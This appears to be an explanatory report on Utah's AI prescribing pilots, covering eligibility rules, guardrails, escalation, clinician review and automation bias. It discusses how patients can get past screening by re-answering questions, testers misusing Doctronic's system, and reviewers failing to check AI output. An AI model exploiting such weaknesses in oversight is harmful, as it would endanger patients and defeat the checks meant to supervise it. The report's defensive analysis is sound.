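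Nolla's app scores acne from facial images taken at five angles and selects a drug from a restricted list, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes patients who score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that usually runs in whole numbers from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. It also excludes nodulocystic acne, which forms deep, painful lumps and can leave scars.

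The AI may prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe controlled substances or oral drugs, including hormones and isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The category excludes patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with organ impairment or a known contraindication (a reason a particular person should not use a drug).

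The first column of the table lists these limits. The other two columns give examples of how a service could apply them and do not describe Nolla's app.

| Nolla's limit | Where the answer could come from | What could happen outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | Date of birth on a verified identity document | Stop, and direct the patient to a family doctor |
| Score of 3.5 or less, no nodulocystic acne | Photographs, plus a question about deep, painful lumps | Referral to a dermatologist |
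| Not pregnant or breastfeeding | A question at every request | A clinician chooses a suitable treatment |
| No contraindication or organ impairment | Questions about illnesses and allergies, compared with pharmacy records | A clinician reviews the case |
| Permitted skin treatments only | The order itself, compared with the approved list | The software blocks the order and alerts a clinician |

The software only estimates the severity score, so it can put a patient on the wrong side of the limit. If the estimate can be wrong by half a point (an invented figure), a patient whom a dermatologist would score 4 could score 3.5 and qualify. A service can reduce this risk by sending everyone who scores between 3 and 3.5 to a clinician, which means more reviews. It also needs a rule for photographs too dark or blurred to score, since a poor picture can make skin look clearer than it is.

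The pregnancy rule is broader than it has to be. Dermatologists generally consider azelaic acid acceptable in pregnancy, so a narrower rule could block tretinoin for pregnant patients and still allow azelaic acid. But excluding pregnant patients altogether is easier to test, and it removes the risk that a programmer will attach the rule to the wrong drug. The disadvantage is that these patients have to wait for a clinician.

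Some contraindications apply to only one drug. Someone who has had ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, should not use clindamycin even on the skin, but could probably use azelaic acid. Holland & Knight notes that Nolla may also prescribe compounded treatments, which a pharmacy mixes to order. If a cream contains two drugs, the software has to apply the exclusions for both.

A list of permitted drugs is safer than a list of banned ones because, with a permitted list, the software refuses any drug that nobody considered. The permitted list still needs a clinical review. Doctronic's originally included a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Federal rules have long exempted that combination from controlled status, so a ban on controlled substances didn't exclude it. Utah later removed it by name.

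### Why fixed rules surround the language model

A language model is good at working out what patients mean. If a patient types "due in March" when asked about her health, the model can recognize that she is pregnant. But its response may change with the wording of a message or after an update, and nobody can test it on every possible conversation. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input. A reviewer can read it, test it just above and below its cutoff, and see when someone has changed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy will require "deterministic, rules-based guardrails" of this kind in any future pilot that starts new prescriptions.

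Nolla limits its system's choice of treatment in a similar way. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company said the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. It selects using facial images and structured data, meaning answers stored in set fields such as "pregnant: no".

For a pregnancy rule, the software could ask a fixed question with three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "not sure", and continue only if the patient chooses "no". The model separately reads everything else she has written and can stop the case if it finds a sign of pregnancy. It can never remove a stop, so a persuasive message can't get a patient past the rule. After the model recommends a drug, a last check compares the order with the permitted list.

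Most of the remaining risk comes from turning conversation into data. If the software covers pregnancy only in free conversation, and the model records "not that I know of" as "no", the rule will run as written but on a wrong answer. A plain question with tick boxes is better for the few facts that matter most.

Identity checks and pharmacy records reduce the number of facts that depend on the patient's word. A verified document shows her age and helps stop her from opening a second account after a refusal. A pharmacy record shows the last dose, other drugs that might interact with it, and the dates of past refills. August AI, which has a Utah pilot for renewals, compares each request with Surescripts data and screens for interactions, gaps and suicidality, according to Holland & Knight. A gap may mean the patient has stopped taking the drug, and restarting some drugs at the full dose is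 dangerous.

Some drugs need their own screening questions. In its May memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed screening patients before every refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, all of which can cause bleeding. The AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician.

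The same memorandum treats the steroid prednisone differently because doctors prescribe it both for long-term use and in short courses that taper off. A patient who has finished a short course still has a genuine bottle with her name on it. The office would therefore bar the AI from renewing short courses. Long-term users would have to see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

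### Exclusions for psychiatric and general renewals

Legion Health's pilot in Utah renews psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants such as sertraline and bupropion. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists what the pilot's agreement excludes: controlled substances, benzodiazepines and other sleeping drugs, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, clozapine, and any drug that needs new lab tests or an electrocardiogram to be renewed safely. The AI can't start a drug, switch it or change the dose.

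Patients must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a psychiatrist and not have been hospitalized for psychiatric care in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the hard stops as suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe adverse effects and a request for human review. TechRepublic adds worsening symptoms and any mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription.

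Nolla can score a photograph, but most of Legion's limits on patients depend on what patients say about themselves. A dispensing record doesn't show a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and a patient who wants her tablets has a reason not to mention one. The limits on drugs are easier to enforce, but a service that bans lithium renewals must still decide whether someone who takes both lithium and sertraline may renew the sertraline. She probably has a more serious illness than the category was meant for, so the safer rule would take into account every drug in her record.

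August AI's category is wider. It covers 30-, 60- or 90-day refills of maintenance drugs for stable adults, and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and dose changes. The software needs a definition of "stable", which the rules could define as the same dose for six months, no hospital stay in that time and no worsening symptoms. Pharmacy records can confirm the dose, but the software has to ask the patient about the rest.

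### Where a stopped case goes

Utah says in its published answers that Nolla's system "automatically blocks or escalates" patients outside its limits. Being blocked and being escalated have very different consequences for patients. A 17-year-old with acne loses little if the app turns her away and suggests her family doctor. But a pregnant woman who can't renew her antidepressant may relapse or have withdrawal symptoms if she suddenly runs out, so she needs a clinician to decide soon. A hard stop on the AI should not interrupt a patient's treatment.

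Under Legion's agreement, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, TechRepublic reports. If a business day has eight hours, a case that the AI stops at 5 p.m. on Friday could reach the queue as late as 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and a clinician would still have to read it. Legion may respond much faster in practice, but a patient who has just described suicidal thoughts needs a crisis line and contact with a person immediately, whatever happens to her prescription.

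A service needs separate routes for immediate danger, clinical questions and failed identity checks. Each route needs a named destination, a time limit and someone responsible for the patient until a clinician accepts the case. The clinician should get the patient's own words, the rule that stopped the case and the date the tablets run out. If only two days' tablets are left, the clinician may want to authorize a short supply while the patient waits for a test.

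Some cases that the rules stop don't need a physician. According to a comment quoted by Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but her pharmacist can. A rule could require a reading from the past six months and send patients without one to a pharmacy to have one taken. A physician would then see only the abnormal results.

Patients and pharmacists can start an escalation too. Utah requires that patients be able to ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and that pharmacists have a direct line to a licensed professional at the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy treats escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly and says its agreements give companies nothing to gain by escalating less. That is the right aim, but a company still saves physician time on every case it doesn't escalate,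 so a sudden fall in escalations calls for an explanation.

### Who bears each kind of error

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 requests, 40 of which fall outside its category. Its screening stops 95% of those 40, or 38, and lets 2 through. It also wrongly stops 10% of the 960 eligible requests, or 96. Clinicians therefore receive 134 stopped cases, nearly three-quarters of them from patients the AI could have served.

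The two patients who get through are at risk of an unsuitable prescription and probably don't know it. A physician who reviews the prescription before it is issued might still catch the mistake, but if the AI prescribes by itself, the next person who might notice is the pharmacist. The 96 eligible patients have to wait, and some may miss doses or pay for a visit. Their requests also create extra work for clinicians or the company that employs them. At an invented five minutes per case, the reviews take eight hours.

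Stricter screening catches more ineligible requests but delays more eligible ones. If the service could catch 39 of the 40 by wrongly stopping 20% of eligible requests, it would protect one more patient and delay another 96. That is a good trade if the one patient is pregnant and about to receive a harmful drug, while the 96 wait two days for acne cream. It looks much worse if the 96 run out of antidepressants and nobody calls them for a week.

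Doctronic's early results suggest that the invented rate of wrongful stops is realistic. According to TechTarget, the AI escalated 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations unnecessary, or about 9% of all cases. Utah's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Two misses in 1,000 would barely change the overall rate of agreement between the AI and physicians. Utah therefore requires Nolla to miss no hard stops, as well as reach a set agreement rate, before it can move to lighter review.

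### How cases get past the rules

Many wrong answers are honest mistakes. A patient may not know that she is pregnant, or may not think of a herbal supplement as medicine. Asking patients whether their period is late or whether they are trying to conceive will identify some who may be pregnant but would answer "no" to "Are you pregnant?" The question about medicines should mention supplements, painkillers and anything bought without a prescription.

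Other patients learn which answers end the session. Someone whose request stops when she mentions suicidal thoughts can start again and deny them. The software should keep her first answers and send any important change to a clinician. Doctronic's protocol calls for escalation when the AI detects conflicting information. Keeping the earlier answers is better protection than hiding the reason for a stop. Hiding it could make the rules harder to evade, but a pregnant patient needs to know that a drug may harm her baby. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system when people deliberately misused it.

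Missing records cause a different problem because the rule has nothing to check. Software that looks for an abnormal kidney test will find none in a patient who has never had the test. Every rule that depends on a record should therefore have three possible results: acceptable, unacceptable and missing. When Doctronic's reviewing physicians didn't agree to a renewal the AI had recommended, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

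A patient can also have two conditions, only one of which belongs in the category. A woman with moderate acne, irregular periods and new facial hair may have polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that can affect fertility. Her photographs might score 2.5, well inside Nolla's limit, and a cream might improve her skin while the disorder goes undiagnosed. Asking her one question about her periods could be enough to refer her to a clinician.

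Renewals have the same difficulty. A patient may be doing well on bupropion for depression but have developed epilepsy since her last visit, and bupropion makes seizures more likely. If the software asks only about her mood, she will pass the screening. Her pharmacy record might show a new epilepsy drug, which is one reason to check the whole record rather than just the drug she wants renewed.

A patient can become ineligible after she gets her prescription. If she becomes pregnant in the second week of a 90-day supply, she may not see the eligibility questions again for nearly three months. Shorter supplies bring her back sooner but give her more chances to run out. The Utah office's proposal for apixaban and similar drugs calls for a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and physician reviews twice a year after that. The service should repeat all its eligibility questions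 at each refill and give patients an easy way to report changes in between. For acne, it also needs a limit on how long the AI may continue a treatment that isn't working.

### When the category grows

TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of "scope creep" in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot. Once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. A service might make changes that each seem small, such as raising a severity limit from 3.5 to 3.7, adding one drug or accepting 17-year-olds. After a year, it could be treating patients the original reviewers never considered.

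Nolla's contract has some protection against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* relaxes state rules only for services described in the company's proposal. All the parties, including the state's licensing division, must sign any amendment, so the division can refuse a change. By contrast, the earlier Doctronic agreement lets the AI office's director amend the company's protocol in writing after consulting the division.

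Oral antibiotics would be an obvious addition to an acne service, and ASCO AI in Oncology describes oral drugs as "not currently offered". Doxycycline, a common choice, can discolor a baby's teeth if the mother takes it later in pregnancy, and iron tablets interfere with its absorption. Adding it would mean new questions, new checks against other medicines and a new estimate of how many unsuitable patients get through screening. A service should treat such an addition as a new category and test it separately.

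The program can widen too, even if each contract stays narrow. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three pilots Utah added in October could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. Utah began with renewals and within a year had approved an AI to start treatment. This progression may be reasonable, but evidence from the renewals gives regulators little basis for judging whether software can diagnose acne.

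A category can also grow without anyone changing a rule. If an update makes Nolla's software score the same faces 0.3 lower on average, patients who would have scored 3.7 now score 3.4 and qualify. The written limit is still 3.5, so a reviewer who reads only the rules won't notice. The service can detect the change by testing every new version, before patients use it, on a fixed set of photographs and patient histories that clinicians have already judged, including many close to the limit.

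## Arranging the clinician's review

Eligibility rules keep unsuitable cases away from the AI, but a clinician still makes the final decision in the remaining cases. Services arrange this in three main ways. The clinician can see the patient as usual with the AI's advice on screen, or form a provisional view before the advice appears. Alternatively, the AI interviews the patient and drafts a plan, which a clinician later approves, changes or refuses. These arrangements differ in how much the clinician knows about the patient when deciding and how much of the clinician's time they take.

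### Advice on screen during the visit

Clinicians at the Penda clinics in Nairobi see the AI's advice during the visit. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the AI with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. On a video call she couldn't have used a stethoscope, but she could still have asked the parent more questions, which a clinician who approves a written plan hours later often can't do.

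Clinicians can easily disregard advice on a screen. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings from the Penda trial, clinicians fully followed only a fifth, and experts working with Agweyu and colleagues judged the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases.

Showing advice during the visit doesn't seem to save time either. The median visit in that trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, simulated visits took about 11% longer when physicians had AI advice. A telemedicine company that wants to treat more patients with the same staff therefore has a reason to prefer drafts that clinicians approve later.

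### How g-AMIE withholds advice

Google's g-AMIE is the most thoroughly described system of this last kind. It is allowed to collect the information needed for individual medical advice, but not to give that advice. Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a drug, test or lifestyle change, that fits the patient's situation.

One part of g-AMIE interviews the patient, then gives them a summary to correct. A second part checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. A third part writes a note and drafts a message to the patient.

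The supervising physician uses a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The full transcript is on the left. The note is in the middle, with separate sections for what the patient reported, measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The draft message is on the right. The physician can edit the draft message and every section of the note, but not the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

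### Testing g-AMIE in simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios. An actor played each one once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take the history by text, withhold advice, and write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the results.

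| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

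g-AMIE did well, but the physicians who reviewed its work added little to its diagnoses. Their edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They did tend to improve the plans for follow-up. The independent raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of scenarios.

This may be because the drafts were already good, which left less room for improvement. The reviewers' lack of training in the task may also have contributed, and they and the raters may have wanted different things from a note. Even so, the study gives a service little reason to assume that a physician's approval makes a good draft more accurate, though approval does make a licensed person accountable for the decision.

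In one case, g-AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely for that reason. The note made sense on its own, so a physician would have had to read the transcript to find the mistake. The study's reviewers generally corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's.

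Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. This is only a rough estimate of the time saved because it compares two separate studies, and the difference might be smaller for telephone calls, since typing is a slow way to consult. A real service would also have needed more clinician time in the four scenarios where the physician didn't accept g-AMIE's message. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

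Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. The clinicians weren't used to text interviews or to withholding advice, so the study probably underestimates their ability. The actors followed constructed scenarios that don't represent the patients of a real practice. Only one rater judged whether each interview contained advice, and raters often disagree about this. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study.

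The reviewers also didn't know which cases came from AI. This made the comparison fairer, but physicians in a real service would know, and might check the AI's work more or less carefully as a result.

### Studies with real patients

Google has since tried a related system, AMIE, on real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care visit. Unlike g-AMIE, it told patients about possible diagnoses, which they could discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but none had to. On three occasions the physician added something or corrected a mistake, such as a past operation that the AI had described as upcoming.

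The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who didn't know the source of each management plan judged the AI's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, because they could examine patients and read both the patients' records and the AI's transcript.

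Review can also fail simply because the clinician hasn't read the AI's output. In the study, clinicians completed surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of them they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary beforehand. The AI wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to email the documents. Missing the documents did little harm because the clinicians still saw the patients themselves. If they had only been approving a plan, nobody would have reviewed those cases.

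The study had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Each patient also needed two clinicians, one to watch the chat and one to provide care. That staffing is reasonable for a first trial but too expensive for a routine service.

The French company Alan has supervised its chatbot Mo about as closely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. The doctor then reviews the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. This catches errors early, but the service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors can follow.

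A larger study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, involved 802 American adults and tested an AI that helps people prepare for appointments. It didn't test clinician review. Patients' ratings of the experience had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so patient satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI interview was clinically good.

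A nationwide randomized study of conversational AI in virtual care may provide better evidence. Google is running it with the telehealth company Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for another. In an experiment described in *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray agreed with the AI more often and relied on it too much when it was wrong. Those who made a provisional reading first rarely changed it when the AI disagreed, so they made little use of the AI.

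*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a Stanford-led trial in general diagnosis that compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before or after they gave their own answers. In late 2024 and early 2025, 70 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%. Physicians with only ordinary reference sources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

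The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did about nine points better. The AI in this trial was stronger than the unaided physicians, so leaning toward its answer usually helped. It might not help with a prescription renewal when the AI lacks a recent kidney test. The trial also used written cases, which supply all the facts that a remote clinician would have to find.

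The AI was also less independent when it went second, because it had already seen the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. A service that wants an independent second opinion should have the software save the AI's answer before the AI receives the clinician's.

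Unlike the radiologists, many physicians in the Stanford-led trial changed their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system set out where the two opinions differed and criticized each diagnosis, and the physicians had to revise or confirm their answers. Both features may have helped, although the tasks in the two studies were very different.

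For the patient renewing lisinopril, the screen could show her answers, dispensing record and test results, and hide the AI's recommendation until the physician chooses "renew", "refuse" or "need more information". If the physician and the AI disagreed, the physician would have to give a reason before finishing. The extra step takes time, and Everett and colleagues found that cases took a little longer when the physician went first, though the difference could be due to chance. A service that doesn't have time to do this for every case could do it for a random sample. Agreement in those cases would be more informative than usual, because the physician wouldn't have seen the recommendation. The physician would still depend on the questions the AI had asked the patient.

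### What a reviewer needs to make a real decision

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that can fail because of workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step. A telemedicine service can prevent some of these failures before it hires reviewers.

The reviewing physician needs the source information as well as the AI's summary. Suppose the patient on lisinopril writes that she has "a bit of a tickle, mostly at night", and the summary lists "no significant cough". A dry cough is a known side effect of the drug, so the physician should be able to see the patient's own words beside the summary. The physician also needs the photograph of the bottle, the dispensing record, the dates of any tests and a list of what is missing.

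The physician must also be able to reach the patient. In interviews after the g-AMIE study, reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care. One question about the cough might resolve the case, but a physician who can only approve or reject has to guess or send the patient elsewhere. If the patient doesn't answer, the physician needs a way to keep the case open and, where it is safe, authorize a few days' tablets.

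A license doesn't make a physician competent in every condition. Someone who reviews antidepressant renewals, for example, should be able to recognize early mania when a patient describes sleeping little and feeling wonderful. Confidence is a poor guide to competence. In the g-AMIE study, the early-career physicians were usually surer of their assessments and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but independent raters didn't find their work better. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which discusses bone marrow analysis, argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' skills because meaningful oversight depends on those skills. A telemedicine service could maintain its reviewers' skills by having them regularly treat some patients without AI.

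Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse without being penalized. The way a company pays its physicians can undermine the independent judgment that California's new law is meant to protect, even if no written rule does. If a physician earns a fee only for approved prescriptions, she loses money each time she refuses. The fee should be the same whatever she decides, and should allow for cases that take longer. A manager shouldn't be able to pass a refused case to another physician without showing that physician the refusal. If nobody reviews a request in time, the software should alert someone and never approve the request by default.

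### What to log

A log can show whether reviewers have what they need and use it. For each case, the service should keep the AI's original draft, the software version, the information on the reviewer's screen and the final decision. The table lists what else to record about the review.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active time on the case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the facts | An open window can look like careful work |
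| Sources the reviewer opened | Whether she checked the summary against the transcript | Opening a page isn't the same as reading it |
| Edits to the draft | Mistakes the AI keeps making | An edit may change only the wording |
| Refusals and requests for information, with reasons | Drugs or questions that often cause trouble | A short menu of reasons can hide the real one |
| Attempts to contact the patient | Whether reviewers can resolve their doubts | Calls from a personal phone may not appear |

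Whether a reviewer opened the sources may be a better measure of her review than how long she spent on it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. The reviewers were apparently AI models, so the results are only suggestive about physicians. When the experimenters falsely told them the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. They corrected the wrong figure in every review where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all the errors they missed were in reviews where they hadn't looked up such a line. A service should therefore be careful about telling its physicians that the AI is nearly always right, especially if its accuracy was measured on a different group of patients.

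Edit counts are harder to interpret. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the notes that clinicians finally signed. Clinicians differed widely in how much they changed, and a small group appeared to restructure whole drafts. The edits typically removed both medical terms and everyday words, and a count can't show whether a cut removed padding or an important symptom. A count also includes edits that involve no clinical decision, such as changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in 50 notes. The service should ask reviewers to mark edits that change the diagnosis, treatment, warnings or follow-up.

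Clinicians need to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. For the lisinopril renewal, the physician can type "BP 128/78 in August, kidney test normal, no cough" in a few seconds. As long as the software doesn't fill in the reason for her, she has to find those facts before she can write them.

A single fast approval proves little because some cases are simple, but a pattern is more informative. Suppose one physician refuses 1% of requests while colleagues with similar patients refuse 9%, and she almost never opens a transcript. Someone should look at her cases and working conditions before blaming her, since she may have the longest queue. If every reviewer almost always approves, it's impossible to tell from the log whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers have stopped looking. Finding out requires test cases with known errors.

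### Review time and staffing

The time allowed for each case largely determines what a reviewer can do. The table shows the clinician time needed for 100 cases and the time each review would allow for each of the eight topics in Doctronic's renewal questions.

| Time per case | Clinician time for 100 cases | Time per topic |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 hours | Nearly 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | About 22 seconds |
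| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | Less than 4 seconds |

A physician with 15 minutes can read the record, call the patient and change the plan. With three minutes, she can probably check a simple renewal if the important facts are on one screen. With 30 seconds, she can read a short summary and approve the prescription, but she can't compare the summary with the transcript or look into a missing test. The AI would then in effect have made the decision, even though her name would be on the prescription.

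Published studies show much smaller time savings than the fastest of these reviews would need. If a full consultation takes 15 minutes, the 40% saving from the g-AMIE study would reduce it to nine minutes, or 15 hours for 100 cases. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians judged AI drafts in 24 cases to be about as good as their own reports, but their total review time didn't fall because they still had to check everything. A renewal can be simpler than a new complaint or a full report, so three minutes may be enough for some patients, but the service has to time its own reviewers to find out.

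An average time target can be misleading even when it looks generous. Suppose a service allows five hours for 100 cases, or three minutes each, but 15 cases need ten minutes because a test is missing, and five need 20 minutes because the physician has to call the patient. Those 20 cases take 250 minutes, which leaves 50 minutes for the other 80, or less than 38 seconds each. The physician can meet the target only by rushing the simple cases or by treating difficult ones as simple.

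A target also discourages refusals. If a physician has 30 seconds per case and a refusal takes ten minutes of calls and notes, one refusal uses up the time for 20 cases. The growing queue puts pressure on her to approve more, even if no one tells her to. Time pressure may also make her mistakes worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

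The financial incentive to shorten reviews grows with the number of requests. Reviewing 1,000 requests a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which would require ten physicians reviewing for five hours each. At 30 seconds per request, two physicians could do it. A company that has promised investors or clients that two physicians will be enough will find it hard to pay for ten.

A safer method is to have physicians review a few hundred real cases with full records and no speed target, and then staff the service based on how long those reviews took, including the slow ones. The service can set a maximum number of cases per hour but should not set a minimum. When requests exceed what the reviewers can handle, it should accept fewer new ones, tell patients how long they will wait, and prioritize those about to run out of tablets.

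## Testing whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Reviewers may miss a bad recommendation even when they have full records and plenty of time. A service can test them with a mix of cases in which it knows the AI is wrong and cases in which it knows the AI is right. The test needs both, because a physician who rejected every recommendation would catch every error without being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

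The service then counts the errors the physician catches, the errors she misses and the correct recommendations she overturns. An error counts as caught only if her final decision is correct. If she notices a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong dose, the error doesn't count as caught, because the patient would still get a wrong dose.

### When review makes care worse

In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 renewal decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. The physician catches 30 of the errors and misses 20. She also overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions, so 39 decisions are wrong after her review. The service could truthfully say that she catches 60% of the AI's errors, but her review reduces the number of wrong decisions by only 22%.

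The physician overturns only 2% of the AI's correct decisions, but there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so these mistakes cancel most of the benefit of catching the AI's errors. The table shows what happens if the AI's accuracy changes and the physician's two rates stay the same.

| AI errors in 1,000 decisions (invented) | Errors caught (60%) | Correct decisions overturned (2%) | Errors after review |
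|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if the physician catches more errors than she adds. For this physician, the break-even point is about 32 AI errors in 1,000 decisions. If the AI makes fewer than that, her review increases the total. A less attentive physician can increase the number of errors even with the original AI. If she catches only 15 of the 50 errors and still overturns 19 correct decisions, 54 decisions end up wrong instead of 50.

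These totals count every error equally, but review that adds a few short delays may still be worthwhile if it stops dangerous prescriptions. The service should therefore count dangerous approvals and needless refusals separately, and decide before the test how many delays it would accept to prevent one dangerous prescription.

### Experiments with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.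 About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those who received faulty advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% of cases with unaltered advice in the first group and 76% of cases in the second. The averages seem to cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger in the three where the second group's advice was faulty.

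The trial had no group without AI, which limits what it can show about automation bias. The physicians who got faulty advice also did not get the correct advice that helped the others. The 14 points therefore reflect the difference between good and bad advice, and the physicians who got bad advice might have done nearly as badly with none.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases to treat, some with an AI's predictions and some without. The patients were in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that can have several causes at once. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, seeing its predictions lowered the share of correct treatment choices from 62% to 50%.

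Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, report how often clinicians wrongly overturned correct advice, which neither of the previous studies does. They had 59 nurses and nine physicians each judge 21 short cases, 11 of which came with wrong advice. Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less. A service that only asks its reviewers how much they trust the AI would not learn how often they accept wrong advice.

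Review was useful in that experiment, where the AI was right in 48% of cases and the participants made the right choice about its advice in 66%. But if reviewers caught errors and overturned correct decisions at the same rates as those participants, they would catch 25 of the 50 errors in the 1,000 invented renewals and overturn about 156 correct decisions, leaving about 181 errors. At those rates, review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about a quarter of cases.

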